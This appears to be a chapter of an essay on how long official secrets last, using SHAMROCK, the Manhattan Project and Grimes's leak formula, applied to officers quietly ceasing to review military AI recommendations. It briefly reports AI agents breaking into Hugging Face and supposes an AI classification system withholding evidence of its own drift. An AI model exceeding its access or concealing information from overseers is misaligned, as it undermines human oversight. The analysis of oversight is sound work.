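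Secrecy matters most when the disclosure lag (the time between the start of a hidden practice and its discovery by a given outside body) is longer than the time in which people can still reverse AI drift. Nobody has measured how long drift stays reversible, but it probably depends more on staff than on software. American officers usually change posts every two or three years, so after three years hardly anyone at the imaginary ten-officer headquarters would remember when officers spent five minutes on each recommendation, or be able to teach others to work that way again.

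### How long earlier secrets lasted

The lag for a single secret can differ enormously from one outsider to another.

| Hidden practice | Began | Who learned of it | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the atomic bomb | 1942 | Soviet intelligence | By early 1943 | A year or less |
| Building the atomic bomb | 1942 | Seven leaders of Congress | February to June 1944 | About two years |
| Building the atomic bomb | 1942 | The public | August 1945 | About three years |
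| Copying international telegrams (SHAMROCK) | August 1945 | Two committee chairmen | June 1948 | Under three years |
| Copying international telegrams (SHAMROCK) | August 1945 | A Senate committee, then the public | 1975 | Thirty years |
| Predelegation of nuclear weapons | May 1957 | Readers of a historian's article | 1983 | About 26 years |
| Predelegation of nuclear weapons | May 1957 | Readers of the instructions themselves | April 2001 | About 44 years |
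| Complete American weapons on allied alert aircraft | January 1960 | Five members of the Joint Committee | November to December 1960 | Under a year |
| Bombing Cambodia | March 1969 | Readers of the *New York Times* | May 1969 | 52 days |
| Bombing Cambodia | March 1969 | A Senate committee, from a named witness | July 1973 | Over four years |
| The Soviet Perimeter system | 1985 | Readers of the *New York Times* | October 1993 | About eight years |
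| Unapproved numbers on the NSA's alert list | May 2006 | The surveillance court | January 2009 | 32 months |
| Unapproved numbers on the NSA's alert list | May 2006 | The public | September 2013 | Over seven years |
| Brief checks of Lavender's targets | October 2023 | Readers of +972 Magazine | April 2024 | Under six months |

A few legislators or judges often found out years before the public did, which is sometimes soon enough. The surveillance court could restrict the NSA in 2009, even though telephone customers did not learn about it until 2013. But the seven leaders of Congress who knew about the atomic bomb had promised to help hide it.

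The atomic bomb's three years of secrecy are a poor guide to how quickly outsiders discover things, because the secrecy ended when the government announced the bomb after using it. Military commanders would not plan a similar announcement that their officers had stopped checking AI systems.

The table also leaves out every secret that nobody has exposed. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, cites the philosopher David Coady, who points out that nobody can give an example of a secret that is still secret, however many there are. Short-lived secrets are missing too, since historians rarely write about a plan that leaked within a week. But the unexposed secrets are more worrying, because some may concern practices that are still going on.

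### Thirty years of telegrams

Project SHAMROCK began as a wartime measure, and the government kept it going in secret for thirty years after the war ended.

During the Second World War, American law gave military censors access to all international telegrams, and the censors passed copies of foreign messages to military intelligence. This arrangement was supposed to end with the war. In August 1945, days after Japan agreed to surrender, the Army sent two men to New York to ask the telegraph companies to let it continue.

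The best account of what followed is the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* (1976), part of Senator Frank Church's investigation of the intelligence agencies. An official at the telegraph company ITT refused the Army. A vice president of Western Union agreed to cooperate unless the attorney general ruled the copying illegal. The Army's men then went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company that refused. ITT's president gave in, provided the attorney general approved, and RCA's president agreed on the same condition. The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. The committee found no document in which the attorney general gave his approval that summer, but ITT and Western Union had begun cooperating by September 1.

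The companies still worried about the law. In December 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal assured ITT and RCA that the government would not prosecute them, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The following June, his department told the chairmen of the Senate and House Judiciary Committees about the arrangement and asked for a change in the law to permit it. The Senate committee approved the change in a closed session, but some members did not support it and Forrestal's representative did not want the full Senate to debate it, so the bill went no further. Two senior members of Congress had thus learned of the program within three years, and there is no sign that either passed this on.

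The NSA took over SHAMROCK in 1952. At first it could do little with most of the telegrams, which people sorted by hand to find foreign messages. A former official remembered receiving "miles and miles and miles" of punched paper tape. Then RCA began storing its messages on magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA's computers could search them for particular names. From 1967, the agency's watch list included Americans active in the civil rights and antiwar movements. In later years its analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

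The companies never learned that the NSA was looking for anything except foreign messages, and they never asked. A new storage format had turned a program for reading foreign governments' telegrams into one that could also pick out individual Americans, and nobody outside the NSA had decided whether that was acceptable. This change was a lot like AI drift, except that people still chose the names on the list, so they had not lost control of the computers.

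Hardly anyone was in a position to notice. Only the NSA's director, its deputy director and one lower-level manager were responsible for SHAMROCK, and the same person held the manager's job for eighteen years. Louis Tordella, the deputy director from 1958 to 1974, said he sometimes went years without hearing about it. As far as he knew, no president after Truman had heard of it. In 1968 a Western Union vice president found the NSA's microfilm machine in the company's transmission room. When the company asked the NSA's courier what the arrangement was based on, he said he was from the Defense Department and did not know. Western Union kept supplying some messages until 1972.

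### How the Senate found SHAMROCK

The Church Committee assigned two staff members, Britt Snider and Peter Fenn, to investigate the NSA. The Congressional Research Service could offer them only a paragraph from a government manual and an inaccurate magazine article. The two Senate committees responsible for the NSA's funding each had only one employee cleared to know about the agency, and neither employee had heard of anything improper. In *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, Snider recalls that they also tracked down some retired NSA staff, whose most serious complaints were about parking spaces and a few cases of attendance fraud.

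They finally got a lead from another agency's papers. As head of the CIA, James Schlesinger had ordered employees to report any past abuses they knew of. In May 1975 the committee obtained their answers, about 800 pages known as the "family jewels". One entry mentioned an office in New York where the NSA copied telegrams. The CIA had rented it in 1966, posing as a television tape business, so that NSA couriers wouldn't have to take the tapes to Maryland and back every day.

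Snider now knew what to ask, but he waited weeks for a reply. The NSA then offered to tell only Church and the committee's senior Republican. It briefed Snider only after newspapers had printed parts of the story that summer. Schlesinger, who had become defense secretary, had already ended SHAMROCK on May 15. The NSA said he ended it because it no longer produced much of value and the risk of exposure had grown.

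President Ford telephoned committee members to ask them not to publish, and his attorney general argued in person that disclosure would damage national security. The committee voted to publish anyway, and Church read its report aloud on November 6, 1975. The NSA had assured the committee that it had examined all its SHAMROCK documents, but in March 1976 the Defense Department revealed that a lower-level NSA employee had been holding another file, which contained the Army's account of the 1945 visits to New York. Nine more documents turned up in the National Archives that April.

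Snider had argued against naming the companies. He believed they had acted out of patriotism, and he feared other firms would refuse to help the government if it could not protect them from embarrassment and lawsuits. Customers did sue, but Snider later concluded that companies had kept cooperating, with written agreements and more legal advice. He also concluded that the investigation had made the NSA far more careful with Americans' messages, though the agency's later trouble with its alert list suggests it was not always careful enough.

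The committee had legal powers, a cleared staff and a public that Watergate had made suspicious of official secrets, but it still needed a lucky reference in another agency's files. A committee looking for a fall in the time officers spent on review would need even more luck to find a document that mentioned it.

### What are the odds that someone talks?

SHAMROCK lasted partly because so few people understood it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how much the number matters. He wanted to show that a conspiracy as large as a faked Moon landing would soon come apart. For a secret that a constant number of people know, his formula is:

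L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here L is the chance that at least one person has exposed the secret after t years, N is the number of people who know it, p is the chance that any one of them exposes it in a given year, and e is about 2.718. The chance that everyone keeps quiet for a year is (1 − p)^N, so φ is the chance that at least one person exposes the secret in that year.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders had exposed: the NSA's PRISM program of internet surveillance, unscientific testing at the FBI's forensic laboratory, and the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. His estimates ranged from about four leaks per million people per year for PRISM to about 245 for the FBI laboratory.

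At the lowest rate, a secret known to 120,000 people has about a 69 percent chance of coming out within three years, and one known to 500 people has about a 0.6 percent chance. At the highest rate, the chances are 95 percent for 120,000 people and 29 percent for 500. Without a better estimate of p, the formula is of little use for a small secret program, because the result for 500 people ranges from 0.6 to 29 percent.

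The original paper also contained a mathematical mistake. Grimes had used the same formula for groups of constant size and groups that shrink as members die. For the shrinking groups, his curves showed the chance of exposure rising and then falling, which is impossible because an exposed secret stays exposed. Five weeks later, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the formula for these groups with one that adds up the risk over time. The results for groups of constant size did not change.

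Even the corrected formula gives odd results for very large groups. Grimes treats the yearly chance of a leak as if it were the average number of leaks per year, so that average can never exceed one. The calculated chance of a leak within three years therefore can't go much above 95 percent, even if everyone on Earth knew the secret. Multiplying each person's chance of keeping quiet for three years together avoids this problem and gives a 77 percent chance of a leak for the 120,000 people. The answer for 500 hardly changes.

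The inputs are a bigger problem than the algebra. One commenter in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called them "completely unsupportable". For PRISM, Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees, although he knew that far fewer had heard of the program. He chose the high count to make conspiracies look as durable as possible. If only 1,000 people had known, the estimated leak rate per person would be thirty times higher. But Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, points out that Grimes also counted every employee of NASA and other organizations as a conspirator, and did not consider that a small group inside one of them might keep the secret.

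The same objection applies to the Manhattan Project, because most of its 120,000 workers did not know its purpose and so could not have revealed it. Nobody has a reliable count of those who did know, so the 69 percent is not an estimate of the chance that the project would leak.

Grimes also assumes that each person's decision to talk is independent of everyone else's, as he states in a later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. In practice, one event can affect many people's decisions at once. Schlesinger's order drew hundreds of pages of admissions from the CIA, while a prosecution can make a whole agency stop talking to reporters.

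Grimes treats one leak as enough to expose a secret, but people may not believe a leak or may not care. John Raper described Los Alamos in his Cleveland Press column in 1944, yet the atomic bomb stayed secret for another seventeen months. William Beecher's story on Cambodia changed little. Hagen argues that a conspiracy may need only to keep most people from believing its secret, or to make them feel powerless to do anything about it.

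For drift, the hardest number to estimate is N, the number of insiders who know the secret, because perhaps nobody at the headquarters has worked out the trend. If N is zero, no insider can leak the trend, however long the war lasts. An outsider would have to work it out from several people's small complaints.

### If AI replaces the people who could leak

As AI replaces people in a secret program, fewer people can report what happens there afterward. Suppose 10,000 people know a secret and AI takes over their work so quickly that their number halves every year. At Grimes's lowest leak rate, the corrected formula gives about a 5 percent chance of exposure over three years. If all 10,000 had stayed, the chance would be about 11 percent.

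The real effect might be smaller, because a dismissed analyst can still describe how her office worked when she left. She may also be angrier and less worried about her career than when she worked there. The dismissals themselves would also be a clue, because several thousand cleared workers looking for jobs near the same base would be hard to hide from a local newspaper.

But former staff can't describe what changed after they left. An analyst who leaves when people still check half of an AI system's conclusions won't know whether her former office checks none of them two years later. The fewest people would therefore know about the most recent drift, and many of them might have joined too late to have seen the work done any other way.

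AI agents can also expose a program by accident, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. A program with many agents and few people might produce fewer whistleblowers and more break-ins. But an agent that does what its operators want and stays inside its own network would reveal nothing to outsiders.

### How much could AI change in three years?

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling roughly every four months. If the trend continued for three years, that length would double nine times, a 512-fold increase. A system that can now do an hour of a person's work would then be able to do about three months of it.

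At that pace, the 32 months it took the surveillance court to learn about the alert list would cover eight doublings. The court found roughly the same program it had authorized in 2006. A legislature that learned about a military AI system after the same delay might find that the army had replaced it several times.

The four-month figure is uncertain. METR, which makes the best-known measurements of this kind, warned in May 2026 that its results above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. METR found a doubling time of about seven months over the longer period from 2019 to 2025. Three years at that rate would bring about a 35-fold increase, which is still very fast compared with most of the lags in the table.

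These figures measure AI's capabilities, but drift depends on how much people let it do. An army might use old software for years because it distrusts the new version or because its contracts move slowly. But the officers at the headquarters lost most of their review time because the queue grew longer, which required no great advance in AI. Anthropic's index of its own research, which showed Claude taking the lead in about a quarter of the work within six months, comes closer to measuring delegation. An army would probably hand over work more slowly than an AI company, but even at a quarter of the speed, a three-year lag would be long enough to hide a very large change.

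### What could bring the truth out sooner?

Defeat is often the quickest way to expose a fault, though sometimes only insiders hear of it. American submarine captains reported their faulty torpedoes to the Navy, which did not tell the public. A failure also exposes a fault only if it shows what went wrong, and the missile strike on the school in Minab did not. If officers stop checking a system that usually works, there may be no failure for a long time.

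An enemy may learn a secret early but publicize it only later. The Soviet Union tracked American U-2 spy planes over its territory from 1956, but complained mostly in private, partly because it could not shoot them down. After it shot one down in May 1960, the United States claimed to have lost a weather plane, and Nikita Khrushchev then revealed that the Soviets had captured the pilot. American voters learned about the flights from the Soviet leader, four years after he found out. An enemy who worked out that nobody was checking an army's targets might keep quiet even longer to exploit the weakness.

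Large costs attract attention too, as the War Department found when Representative Albert Engel heard about the houses and roads at Oak Ridge. SHAMROCK cost the NSA little because the telegraph companies charged nothing and the program needed only some couriers, copying equipment and a little office space. Data centers for military AI are expensive and easy to see, but lengthening the queue for the same ten officers adds no spending for outsiders to notice.

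Civilians also use AI, which is the most promising difference from the 1940s. If hospitals and banks find that people stop checking a system that is usually right, researchers can publish the results, and a defense committee can ask whether officers do the same. The results would not show what was happening at a particular headquarters, but legislators could use them to decide which figures to demand.

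A government that tried to stop research on how people supervise AI might draw attention to it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb program. If the leading AI companies suddenly stopped publishing their studies of supervision, outsiders would at least know there was something to ask about.

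### Who decides when a secret ends?

If nobody leaks or stumbles on a secret, the public has to wait for the government to declassify it. Under a 2009 executive order from President Obama, the official who classifies a document normally sets a date for its release, often ten years ahead. Agencies have to open most records of historical value after 25 years, unless an exemption applies, and people can request an earlier review. On the 25-year schedule, a 2026 report on officers' review times would stay closed until 2051.

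Requests can take years as well. The National Security Archive waited eight years for Eisenhower's predelegation instructions, until a panel of officials from several agencies ruled on its appeal. Burr reports that State Department historians had chosen the record of a 1958 meeting on the subject for their official series on American foreign policy. They could not print it, presumably because the Defense Department objected. An agency can therefore help decide how long the public waits for a document that would embarrass the agency.

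The people who do this work have far too much of it. The Pentagon has a backlog of roughly 140 million pages in paper records alone. At a minute a page, a hundred full-time reviewers would need nearly twelve years to read it.

On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI for managing sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The trial is to begin on a small scale within six months, using a set of Air Force tools called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the Pentagon's original classification decisions, which determine whether new information is secret. Until now, only specially designated officials, who number in the hundreds, have made those decisions.

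Feinberg has a good argument for trying it. He wrote that the old procedures lead to classification errors and delay the release of important information, which damages public trust. The Air Force had already described high error rates and frequent over-classification. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, agreed that over-classification was a concern and thought automation could reduce it. If ACME cleared harmless records quickly, journalists and historians might get them years earlier.

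Wallin also warned that AI could misclassify information faster than people do, and that an enemy might piece together a secret from many documents that are harmless on their own. Outsiders would have to detect AI systems slipping from human direction in much the same way, by combining scattered figures on staffing and workload. Software that became good at spotting combinations useful to an enemy might therefore withhold combinations that a defense committee needed.

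It isn't clear how much ACME would decide for itself. An "authoritative reference" could be a database of officials' decisions or a system that proposes a marking for an official to approve. The Pentagon did not immediately answer Lawrence's questions about which AI models it would use. If ACME proposed the markings, the officials approving them could end up like the ten officers, clicking through a growing queue. An AI system would then help decide whether outsiders could see evidence of drift, including drift in classification itself.

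The Pentagon could check for this during the trial. Reviewers from another agency could classify a random sample of documents without seeing how ACME had classified them, then compare the results. The sample should include records about how people supervise AI. If ACME had learned from old decisions, it might mark the headquarters' review times secret just because clerks had always marked that kind of spreadsheet secret.
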